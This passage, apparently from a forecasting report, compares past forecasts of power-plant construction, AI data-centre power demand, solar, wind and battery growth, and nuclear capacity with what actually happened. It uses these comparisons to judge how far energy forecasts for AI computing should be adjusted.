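The queues for connecting power plants are just as inflated. By the end of 2025, developers had built only 13% of the capacity they asked to connect from 2000 to 2020 and had withdrawn 75%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data reported by the American Public Power Association. The rest was still pending. The laboratory's earlier *Queued Up* (2024) gave similar figures for requests made from 2000 to 2018. Developers had built 14% of the capacity but 19% of the projects, so smaller projects were evidently more likely to be built.

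A signed connection agreement improves a project's odds of being built, but developers still withdraw over 40% of projects after signing. In New York, more than 100 clean-energy projects totalling over 14,000 MW have completed the connection process since 2019, but NYISO's *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026) reports that only 14 of them, totalling 4,561 MW, are in active construction.

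Projects that get built also take longer than they used to. The median time from request to operation was five years for plants completed in 2023 and over five years by 2025.

Developers' proposed dates have greatly overstated how much capacity would come online. At the end of 2023, developers had proposed to have 1,271 GW running by the end of 2026, 49% of all capacity in the interconnection queues, Latitude Media reported. In 2025, about 50 GW reached operation and developers withdrew 733 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi, which tracks the queues. At that rate, about 150 GW would come online from 2024 through 2026, or 12% of what developers had proposed.

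Much of this comes from developers entering more projects in the queue than they expect to build, which isn't forecasting error in the ordinary sense. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) provides a better test. Every winter it publishes what developers plan to finish in the coming year, and by then most of those plants are already under construction. The table compares its totals for utility-scale plants and batteries with what developers added. The 2025 result is Interconnection.fyi's count, so that row mixes two datasets.

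| Year | Planned at start of year | Added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54.5 GW | 40.4 GW | 74% |
| 2024 | 62.8 GW | 48.6 GW | 77% |
| 2025 | 63 GW | about 50 GW | 79% |

Between a fifth and a quarter of the capacity did not come online in the year it was planned for, even when that was forecast less than twelve months ahead. Much of it was delayed rather than cancelled, so it reappears in the next year's plans.

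Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of US capacity in 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *U.S. Power Grid to Add Record 86 GW of Capacity in 2026* (2026). If they complete the same share of their plans as in the previous three years, they will add 64–68 GW. Only 6.3 GW of the planned capacity is gas, so the accredited capacity will be much lower than either total.

### AI power use against forecasts

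Three estimates of about 30 GW are easy to confuse in discussions of AI's power use. In 2024 Epoch AI projected about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity in the United States by 2030. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, expected AI to need 15 GW worldwide in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. Epoch AI also estimated 30 GW for the whole world at the end of 2025.

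AI's power requirement at the end of 2025 was about twice what Dean had forecast eight months earlier, according to a later estimate by Epoch AI. The two figures are defined similarly enough to compare, since both cover the whole world and count all the power a data centre draws at full load.

Dean's chip forecast was nearly right. He expected the world to have computing power equal to 18 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates about 20 million. They differ more on power per chip. Dean's totals imply about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's imply about 1,500. For an actual H100 and its share of the data centre, Dean allowed 1,000 watts, while Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated 700 watts by 2.5 to get 1,750. If Dean had combined his own chip count with Epoch AI's 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent, he would have forecast 27 GW. Huber and Mills also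 misjudged the power per machine, but their figure was too high.

The 30 GW figure is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives an uncertainty of around 1.5-fold in either direction for most of its figures. It counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, some of which may not be installed in a data center yet, and it doesn't subtract retired ones. But even 20 GW would be a third more than Dean expected.

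Other estimates differ partly because they measure something else. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, projected that generative AI would draw 5 GW at the end of 2025. That figure covers actual consumption by computing hardware and excludes cooling and other kinds of AI. Adding the institute's 30% for overhead brings the total to 6.5 GW. Epoch AI says large AI sites typically use 60–80% of their capacity, which would put average use for its 30 GW at 18–24 GW. The definitions therefore explain only part of the gap, and experts still disagree by a factor of about three on how much electricity AI was using a year ago.

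Two rough calculations put worldwide AI facility power in late 2026 at about 46 GW and 57 GW. The first uses the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database, which had 20.4 GW of facility power in late November. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI computing. If that share still applies, and the other sites need as much power for the same computing, the total is about 46 GW. It could be lower, because the database has grown and may now cover a larger share, or higher, because the remaining sites probably have older chips. The second calculation assumes that power grew 1.9-fold in 2026, as the recent growth in computing and chip efficiency suggests, which would raise the 30 GW to 57 GW. On these figures, Dean's forecast of 29 GW for 2026 was too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and worldwide power is already close to what he expected for the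 end of 2027.

RAND, an American research institute, made a bolder forecast that AI data centres might need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The 2027 figure now looks plausible or slightly low. The 2030 figure would require capacity to grow by more than half every year from now on.

Epoch AI's 2024 projection is harder to score because it covers only the United States and its deadline is four years away. Dean expected five-sixths of AI's power use to be American in 2027. If the same share held at the end of 2025, the United States had 25 GW. If the share was 60%, it had 18 GW. Either way, at the growth rate above, the country passed 30 GW during 2026, about four years early.

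Epoch AI's method made a large miss likely. It started with 40 GW of American data centres of all kinds, assumed 15% growth a year to reach 90 GW in 2030, and subtracted 60 GW for ordinary data centres, which left 30 GW for AI. If the total had been 20% higher, at 108 GW, the amount left for AI would have been 60% higher, at 48 GW. Epoch AI did call its growth assumption "arguably conservative", and noted that cloud companies might shift capacity to AI if it paid better.

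Later projections have climbed steeply. In 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI put American AI capacity at about 5 GW and forecast over 50 GW for 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*. By July 2026, Ostrovsky's extension of the trend reached 100 GW. The 5 GW starting point doesn't fit the other figures. A few months of growth can't explain the gap between it and the 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, unless most of the world's AI chips are outside the United States.

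### Whether AI sites open on time

In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted when five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table shows those dates beside the IT power that Epoch AI listed for each site a year later. The last column estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 and by 1.4, since Epoch AI calls a factor of 1.3 typical. The figure for Colossus 2 is an update, and it makes Colossus 2 the largest site by IT power as well.

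| Site | Predicted to pass 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

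Two sites had clearly passed 1 GW and Abilene probably had. The Microsoft site was eight months past its predicted date and the Meta site six months past, and both were still below 1 GW. When the predictions were made, the projects were well under construction and tracked by satellite, and the predicted dates were two to eight months away. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, the largest site still being built, to be fully running by September 2027, but now expects it to reach its planned size in the second quarter of 2028.

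Estimates of capacity already running can also be wrong. When Epoch AI reviewed OpenAI's Stargate sites in April 2026, it first reported 0.6 GW operating at Abilene. Within a week, a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied only half that, and Epoch AI corrected the figure in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The review found work under way at all seven sites, which have over 9 GW planned by 2029, but also found delays. OpenAI had said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch AI expects Milam County to be finished at the end of 2028 and found no large data centre under construction at Lordstown. OpenAI also dropped a planned 900 MW expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took over the adjacent site, so the cancellation didn't remove the capacity.

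In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) concluded that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open on schedule, a conclusion that has been disputed. Developers had scheduled 16 GW for 2026, of which 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW showed no sign of construction. Delays in the previous year give the conclusion some support. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late and that developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%.

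In February, Sightline's database contained only nine data centre cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and the firm expected 2026 to beat 2025's record for new capacity. After Bloomberg used Sightline's figures in April, other outlets turned them into a claim that developers had cancelled or delayed half of America's data centres.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and under 5% for sites that other developers lease out. They argued that Sightline mainly tracks large public announcements, which are the projects most likely to be delayed, and that two cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. One Texas developer announced a 1.2 GW campus with only 50 MW due in 2026, but some public trackers counted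 all 1.2 GW.

Epoch AI's figures support SemiAnalysis's complaint about Sightline's coverage, although SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset and a forecast that stays the same isn't necessarily right. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, while the chips sold that year would need roughly 16 GW if computing tripled and efficiency improved by 40%. Some of those chips went into existing buildings or storage, but probably not most of them. Sightline's percentage is therefore best read as a slippage rate for publicly announced projects, not for all capacity under construction.

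The length of a delay depends a lot on the developer. In New Jersey, a developer with no American track record promised Nebius the first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven, which is still fast for the industry.

SemiAnalysis has also revised its own dates. In June its researchers moved their forecast for first power at OpenAI's New Mexico campus from 2027 to 2029, but by September they expected gas there in spring 2027.

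### Direction and size of the errors

A reference-class correction adjusts a forecast by the average error of past forecasts of the same kind. These records support quite different corrections:

| Forecast | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' demand growth, 1974 | too high | 24% after five years, 54% after ten |
| Internet electricity use, 1999 | too high | eightfold |
| Capacity in connection queues | too high | about 13% gets built |
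| Plants due within the year | too high | 74–79% of capacity arrives |
| Requests for data-centre power, Texas | too high | fourfold, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Worldwide AI power, one to two years ahead | too low | 1.6- to 2-fold |
| American AI capacity in 2030, made in 2024 | too low | probably reached about four years early |
| Opening dates of the largest AI sites | too early | from almost nothing to eight months or more |

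The AI rows are based on only a few forecasts, all made during one boom. Even a simple forecast can look accurate while growth is steady. In 1973, a forecaster who had simply assumed that electricity demand would grow 7% a year would have had a good record going back 25 years.

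## How accurate solar, wind and battery forecasts have been

Developers finish far fewer power plants than they plan, yet global solar installations have far exceeded official projections. Batteries have also exceeded projections, while offshore wind has fallen short. A modeller who corrects supply forecasts for past errors therefore needs a separate correction for each technology. Knowing what caused the errors also helps, because some causes may no longer apply.

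### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The table compares four editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. The 2010 figures come from the German broadcaster DW and from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2012 figure comes from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012*. The 2015 projection and the total for 2023 come from Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024). pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covers the 2018 edition.

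| Edition | Projection for solar | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 85 GW in total by 2017 | 400 GW by 2017 |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 180 GW by January 2015 |
| 2012 | about 600 GW in total by 2035 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

The IEA updated its starting point every year but kept expecting growth in yearly solar installations to stop. The 2015 edition projected that the world would add an average of 34.4 GW a year until 2040, and the 2016 edition projected 47.3 GW, according to Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*. On a chart of successive editions, each line starts higher than the last and then runs flat, like the NERC fan upside down.

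Battery projections have risen even faster. In 2022 the agency expected 1,296 GW of battery storage worldwide by 2050. Two years later, it expected 1,630 GW by 2030. EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2021* projected that countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have no battery storage in 2025 and only 43 GW in 2030. It also projected that these non-OECD countries would add about 157 GW of renewables a year between 2020 and 2025. China alone added about 336 GW in 2023, based on its 60% share of the world total.

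### The American record

The U.S. Energy Information Administration regularly compares old editions of its *Annual Energy Outlook* with events. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) found that projections for 2006–2021 missed solar generation by an average of 46.2% and wind generation by 29.4%. At least four in five were too low. These are its figures for 2021:

| Edition | Solar (TWh) | Error | Wind (TWh) | Error |
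|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.5 | −98% | 51 | −86% |
| 2010 | 19 | −89% | 199 | −48% |
| 2013 | 38 | −77% | 166 | −56% |
| 2016 | 115 | −30% | 434 | +14% |
| 2019 | 156 | −4% | 356 | −6% |
| Actual | 164 | | 380 | |

Later editions had less time to diverge from actual generation, so comparing projections made five years ahead is fairer. Actual solar generation was 3.9 times the 2007 edition's projection for 2012, 2.6 times the 2010 edition's for 2015, 2.6 times the 2013 edition's for 2018, and only 1.4 times the 2016 edition's for 2021.

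These percentages make the errors look more important for total electricity supply than they were. The 2013 edition underestimated solar generation in 2021 by 126 TWh, which was about 3% of American electricity sales. The agency's projections of total sales were off by 7.4% on average, or about 280 TWh at 2021 levels.

The model also requires total generation to match demand, so a projection with too little solar has too much of something else, usually coal. The 2013 edition expected 1,663 TWh of coal power in 2021, but coal plants generated 899 TWh. A timeline modeller who used that edition would have projected the wrong mix of power plants but no shortage of electricity.

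### Whether changes in policy explain the errors

The IEA replies that its projections reflected the policies governments had adopted or proposed at the time, and that they later adopted stronger ones. Its main example is China, which greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007. American projections have a similar problem because they assume that tax credits will expire on schedule, but Congress has repeatedly extended them. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) also cites falling costs, more productive wind and solar plants, and state laws requiring renewable power.

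American wind projections give this explanation some support. After a new law changed the incentives in 2009, the U.S. Energy Information Administration updated that year's Outlook to project 66 GW of wind capacity by 2014, almost exactly the actual figure. However, its 2022 review, which also uses the updated edition, lists only 84.5 TWh of projected wind generation for 2014, less than half the actual output. The two projections are hard to reconcile, so the example is weaker evidence than the capacity figure alone suggests.

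In December 2015 Congress extended the wind and solar credits again. The next edition raised projected solar generation in 2021 from 52 to 115 TWh and wind from 232 to 434 TWh. The solar revision closed 56% of the gap between the earlier projection and actual generation, while the new wind projection was too high. The agency was also revising other model inputs around that time, so the new law accounts for only part of these changes.

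Policy explains much less of the error in the IEA's solar projections. The 2012 Outlook included a "450 Scenario", in which governments do enough to limit warming to about 2°C. In that scenario, solar generates 376 TWh in 2020, compared with 282 TWh under existing policies. At the output per gigawatt implied by the Outlook's 2035 figures, 376 TWh would take about 270 GW of panels, and the world already had 400 GW in 2017. The scenario has solar generating 1,371 TWh in 2035, which would take about 970 GW, and the world had passed that capacity by 2023. The world installed more solar than the scenario projected even though governments had done much less about climate change than it assumed.

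The agency's more recent net-zero scenario may have the same problem. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland, who studied every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, point out in pv magazine that yearly solar additions in the 2022 net-zero scenario peak at 657 GW in 2040, only 11% above what the world installed in 2024. They favour a fully renewable energy system and expect far more solar, up to 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s, but their comparison doesn't depend on that view.

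The IEA also publishes forecasts, as distinct from scenarios, in its renewables reports, and these have been too low as well. In May 2020 it expected the pandemic to severely disrupt construction, but a year later it raised its forecast for 2021 additions by nearly 40% (Carbon Brief, *‘Exceptional new normal’*, 2021). It then raised its five-year forecast by 76% in two years (Carbon Brief, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*).

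### Learning curves

A learning curve describes how a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. The cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, doubles:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Solar panels have historically become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling, according to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. That corresponds to a b of 0.32–0.42.

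If the world had kept adding 100 GW of solar a year after 2017, roughly as the 2018 Outlook expected, capacity would have grown from 400 GW to 2,400 GW in 20 years. This sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which would cut the cost to 56% of its starting level at a 20% learning rate (0.8^2.6), or to 47% at a 25% rate.

Koomey asks why buyers wouldn't install more panels each year as the price fell by half. He also argues that if government policies had caused the rapid growth of the previous decade, keeping those policies should have kept solar growing, yet the agency projected that growth would stop at once. He suspects that the agency's model arbitrarily limited how much solar and wind a grid could take, but he doesn't show that it did.

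The agency's cost assumptions may have been more reasonable than its critics imply. In 2012 it expected solar power to become 40–60% cheaper in most regions by 2035, while capacity grew from 67 GW to 600 GW. At learning rates of 20–25%, that much growth would cut costs by 51–60%. The agency's larger mistake was underestimating how much solar people would install. Once sales beat the projection, panels got cheaper sooner, which increased sales further. The 2012 Outlook projected that solar would cost more than wholesale power in every region until 2035, but by 2024 the agency found new solar and onshore wind cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants almost everywhere.

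A learning curve doesn't prove that higher production lowers prices, since lower prices also increase production. Prices can also fall for temporary reasons. Solar power became 44% cheaper between early 2010 and early 2012, partly because purified silicon had become much cheaper and factories could make far more cells than they were selling. Several large manufacturers went bankrupt.

Forecasters also have to decide what to count as one product. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. It finds that reasonable models with the same learning rate give quite different costs, depending on how much manufacturers learn from other designs and other regions.

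### Cost forecasts tested on past data

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) turns learning curves into probabilistic forecasts. Costs follow the curve on average but vary randomly from year to year, so the forecast is a range that widens with time. The method had already passed tests on more than 50 technologies. In such a test, researchers forecast from a past year using only the data available then, and compare the forecast with later costs. Repeating this for many starting years shows whether the errors are as large as the forecast ranges imply.

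The researchers applied the method to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers in three scenarios for the world's energy system. They estimated that a fast move to clean energy would cost trillions of dollars less than continuing with fossil fuels. But the method forecasts costs for a given amount of construction, which each scenario assumes, so it would not have corrected the IEA's main error, which was about how much solar the world would build.

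Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested statistical models against expert judgement on six energy technologies for which they had both actual costs and past expert estimates. The models extrapolated cost either from cumulative output, as in a learning curve, or from time alone, as in Moore's law. For each technology, the researchers made forecasts from several past years and compared them with costs in 2019.

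The models' ranges included the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which suggests overconfidence given their record. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), recent studies find that many cost projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries.

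When a new technology has too little data for a model, experts are often the only source, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. One solution, which Sievert and colleagues describe in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, is to ask experts easier questions: how complex a design is and how much each project has to be customised. The researchers then use learning rates from existing technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to make heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

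### Why small factory-made products beat forecasts

Complexity and customisation explain much of the difference between solar panels and large power plants. A factory makes millions of nearly identical panels, so engineers can test an improvement quickly and apply it to every later panel. Builders of a large plant adapt the design to one site and may wait years before using what they learned on the next plant.

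Small products also need less money and carry less risk per purchase, which *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* gives as a reason they can spread faster than large centralised ones. A household can buy a few panels and a power company a few million, and neither has to finance a plant that earns nothing until it is finished. Faster growth brings the next doubling of output, and the next price cut, sooner. The same paper notes that the growth of small products is also harder to project, because it depends on many local conditions besides technology.

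Solar and batteries also started from almost nothing. Between 2011 and 2023, solar capacity doubled more than four times. The capacity of a mature technology such as gas turbines can't double that often, so its costs would fall much more slowly even with the same learning rate.

### Offshore wind and recent American forecasts

Offshore wind turbines are also built in factories, but a wind farm at sea needs foundations suited to its seabed, special ships, a port and a cable to shore. The 2012 Outlook projected 40 GW of offshore wind by 2020, and the world had about 35 GW at the end of that year. The United States had only 42 MW of its projected 3 GW. Onshore wind reached roughly 700 GW worldwide, compared with the 546 GW projected in the same Outlook.

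Governments' targets for offshore wind have been further off than that projection. In 2021 the Biden administration set a target of 30 GW in American waters by 2030. When President Trump halted new federal leases in January 2025, developers had only a few gigawatts operating or under construction. A project that starts now is unlikely to finish by 2030.

*What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook* (Nystrom, 2025) finds that the 2020–2023 editions of this American forecast also overestimated wind and solar as a whole. Nystrom blames pandemic construction delays and the wait for grid connections. Cheaper panels don't shorten that wait. At the end of 2023, the queues held 2,600 GW of projects, 95% of them wind or solar by his account.

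The IEA's 2025 Outlook lowered its figure for American renewable installations in 2035 because of policy changes, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. A projection that assumes current law will be too low if the next law is more generous, as it was for most of the 2010s, and too high if it is less generous. An American modeller therefore can't assume that projections are still biased low.

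### Solar and battery additions up to 2026

Estimates of the solar capacity installed worldwide in 2024 range from about 540 to 593 GW. If the world adds about as much in both 2025 and 2026, it will have roughly 3,300 GW at the end of 2026, twice as much as at the end of 2023.

However, additions of all renewables are falling in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026*. It reports a projected 4,770 GW of additions for 2026–2031, which would still be 57% more than in the previous six years.

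The IEA expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year, barely more than in 2024, so the agency is again forecasting nearly flat annual additions. In November, *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) described a new book about the agency's long run of underestimates. A flat forecast is easier to defend this time because installations have stopped rising for now. For batteries, the forecast in the 2025 Outlook is about 135 GW of additions a year.

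### What this means for data centres

The output per gigawatt in the 2012 Outlook implies that solar panels average about 16% of their rated capacity over a year. At that rate, the 600 GW of solar that the IEA expects the world to add each year would average about 96 GW, while all the world's AI data centres could draw roughly 46–57 GW in late 2026. One year's new panels could therefore generate more electricity than AI uses in a year, but data centres also need power at night, when panels generate nothing, and in winter, when they generate less. For this reason, PJM counts new solar at only 7% of its rating when it calculates accredited capacity.

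Batteries can move some of that electricity into the night. If the 135 GW of batteries expected each year can run for four hours, they store 540 GWh, enough to power about 39 GW of data centres for one 14-hour winter night. Data centre operators would have to outbid grid operators and other buyers for these batteries.

Most off-grid sites will therefore keep their gas generators. Adding solar lets a site burn less gas, which helps where the pipeline contract is too small. But it doesn't reduce the number of engines the site needs, because they still have to carry the whole load when no solar power is available. A larger solar supply than forecast would do little to shorten the wait for engines, transformers or a grid connection.

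A modeller adjusting a five-year solar forecast upwards should start closer to the 1.4-fold error in the 2016 American edition than to the 3.9-fold error in the 2007 one. For the United States, the range should also include outcomes below the forecast. The adjustment applies to yearly solar generation. Only the part of that generation that batteries or other backup can make available around the clock should raise the forecast of computing power.

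## How accurate nuclear fission forecasts have been

Nuclear reactors suit data centres well because nearly all of their capacity is accredited. But forecasts of new reactors have usually been too high, in the worst cases by a factor of ten.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

In December 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would have 850–1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. *Nuclear Power Development* (2004) lists 104 American reactors totaling 98.2 GW in late 2003. The fleet had hardly changed since 2000, so even the low end of the forecast was almost nine times the actual capacity.

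The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body separate from the IEA, made a similar mistake in its worldwide forecasts. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, gives the agency's "most likely" estimates. The table compares them with approximate capacity at the end of each year.

| Year | Forecast made in the mid-1970s | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
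|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 GW | 133 GW | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 663 GW | 246 GW | 2.7 |
| 1990 | 1,350 GW | 318 GW | 4.2 |
| 2000 | 3,600 GW | 350 GW | 10 |

The agency assumed that reactors would make up nearly 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total capacity of about 9,000 GW. The world had roughly 3,400 GW that year, and reactors made up about 10% of it. The agency therefore overestimated total capacity by a factor of 2.6 and the nuclear share by a factor of four, and the two errors multiplied in its forecast of nuclear capacity.

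The reasoning behind the nuclear share was sensible but incomplete. Oil had quadrupled in price, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that a reactor's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. They also listed possible obstacles, including finance, regulation and public opposition, but could not quantify most of them.

A 1962 forecast put American nuclear capacity in 1980 at 40 GW. Forecasts for 1980 rose to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity at the end of 1980 was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest. The later forecasts followed a boom in orders. Utilities planned 30 new nuclear plants in the first nine and a half months of 1967, according to Resources, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept raising its projection. BloombergNEF's data-centre forecast has similarly risen with announcements.

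Utilities cancelled around 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. Electricity demand grew much more slowly than they had expected, so they no longer needed the plants. Construction costs and interest rates had also risen sharply, and regulators imposed new safety rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

### The IAEA's projections since 1980

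By about 1980 the IAEA had lowered its projection for 2000 to 1,030–1,650 GW, still at least three times too high. Forecasters later became too pessimistic, at least about China. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the U.S. Energy Information Administration projected in 2002 that world nuclear capacity would fall considerably by 2020 and that China would add 14 GW. World capacity rose to about 390 GW, and China added around 45 GW.

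Expectations recovered in the 2000s, when many governments planned new reactors. In 2007 the IAEA projected that nuclear capacity would grow from 370 GW to 447 GW by 2030 in its low projection and 679 GW in its high one. The low projection was meant to be cautious, since it included only reactors under construction or firmly planned. Three years later the agency raised it to 546 GW.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and Germany decided to close its own. At the end of 2024, the world had 377 GW of nuclear capacity in operation, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, only 7 GW more than when the IAEA made its 2007 projection. Another 19.7 GW was in suspended operation. Reaching even 447 GW by 2030 would mean finishing or restarting 70 GW in six years, and 64.4 GW was under construction.

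The IAEA has nonetheless raised its projections every year since 2021. Its high case for 2050 rose from 792 GW in the 2021 edition to 950 GW in the 2024 edition, according to Power Technology. The 2025 edition put the low case at 561 GW. This year's edition raised the low case by another 14% and the high case by 5%, to about 640 and 1,040 GW if the percentages in the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* are right. Governments have become more favourable to nuclear power since 2021, but operating capacity has barely grown.

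### Cost overruns by technology

Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent compared the budgets and final costs of 401 electricity projects in a 2014 study. Flyvbjerg and Gardner published a similar comparison in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), using Flyvbjerg's database of large projects. The table shows how far the average project exceeded its budget.

| Type of project | Sovacool and colleagues | Flyvbjerg and Gardner |
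|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 117% | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 71% | 75% |
| Fossil-fuel plants | 13% | 16% |
| Wind farms | 8% | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% | 1% |

The two datasets may include some of the same projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking is still believable because it fits the contrast between factory-made products and large plants adapted to one site.

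American reactors did worse than the average. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 exceeded their cost estimates by an average of 207%, excluding interest. The overruns were larger for most of the later reactors than for the first ones, so the estimates didn't become more accurate with experience. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a 1970s study of the same period, describes an industry that struggled, prospered and then struggled again.

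Researchers disagree about whether reactor construction costs have to rise. France had one utility, standard designs and stable regulation, conditions in which reactors should get cheaper with experience. Grubler found in 2010 that the construction cost per kilowatt had more than tripled between the first and last French reactors. Figures that France's national audit office published two years later suggest that it only about doubled.

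Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus replied in 2016 with construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in several of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that the study left out interest, which grows with every year of delay, and that nobody outside the South Korean industry had checked the industry's cost figures. These objections weaken the South Korean example but don't refute it. A country that builds one design repeatedly seems able to at least hold costs steady, but American companies are now ordering several new designs at once.

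Delay matters more than cost to an AI company, because a rich buyer could pay double for a reactor but couldn't use one that opens five years late.

### Vogtle and China

The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, supply about 2.2 GW between them.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 in service | 2016 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in service | 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost | $14 billion | about $35 billion |

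Georgia's regulators approved the project in 2009, and it took about twice as long as planned. Westinghouse started building before it had finished the detailed design, and its suppliers and workers had little recent experience with reactors. It went bankrupt in 2017. That year, the owners of two identical reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

China builds reactors much faster. Zhangzhou 1, which uses a Chinese design, took just over five years from the start of construction in October 2019 to commercial operation in January 2025. But Sanmen 1, China's first reactor with the same design as Vogtle's, took more than nine years, and the first French-designed reactor at Taishan took about nine. So even a country with an experienced workforce needed roughly four extra years for an unfamiliar design. Nearly all the small reactors that American technology companies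 have ordered also use unfamiliar designs.

### Restarts and uprates

The fastest way to add nuclear capacity is to reopen a closed plant. Owners are preparing to reopen three in the United States. The capacities and dates come from the 2026 World Nuclear News articles *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* and *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart*.

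| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Planned restart | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | end of 2026 | electricity cooperatives |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | early 2029 | Google |

Holtec aimed to restart its Palisades reactor by the end of 2025, but is about a year late. Workers began loading fuel in August 2026 and had to stop when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers built a machine to retrieve it. In late October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, hoped for a restart by the end of November and predicted one by the end of the year (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). On 30 November the reactor was fuelled, but Holtec still had to test its safety systems, heat it, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

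Constellation says its Crane reactor, formerly Three Mile Island 1, is ahead of its original 2028 restart date. Federal regulators let the company transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from another of its plants (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026), so it avoided part of the wait for a connection. Few other closed American reactors are candidates for a restart, because owners have already largely dismantled most of them.

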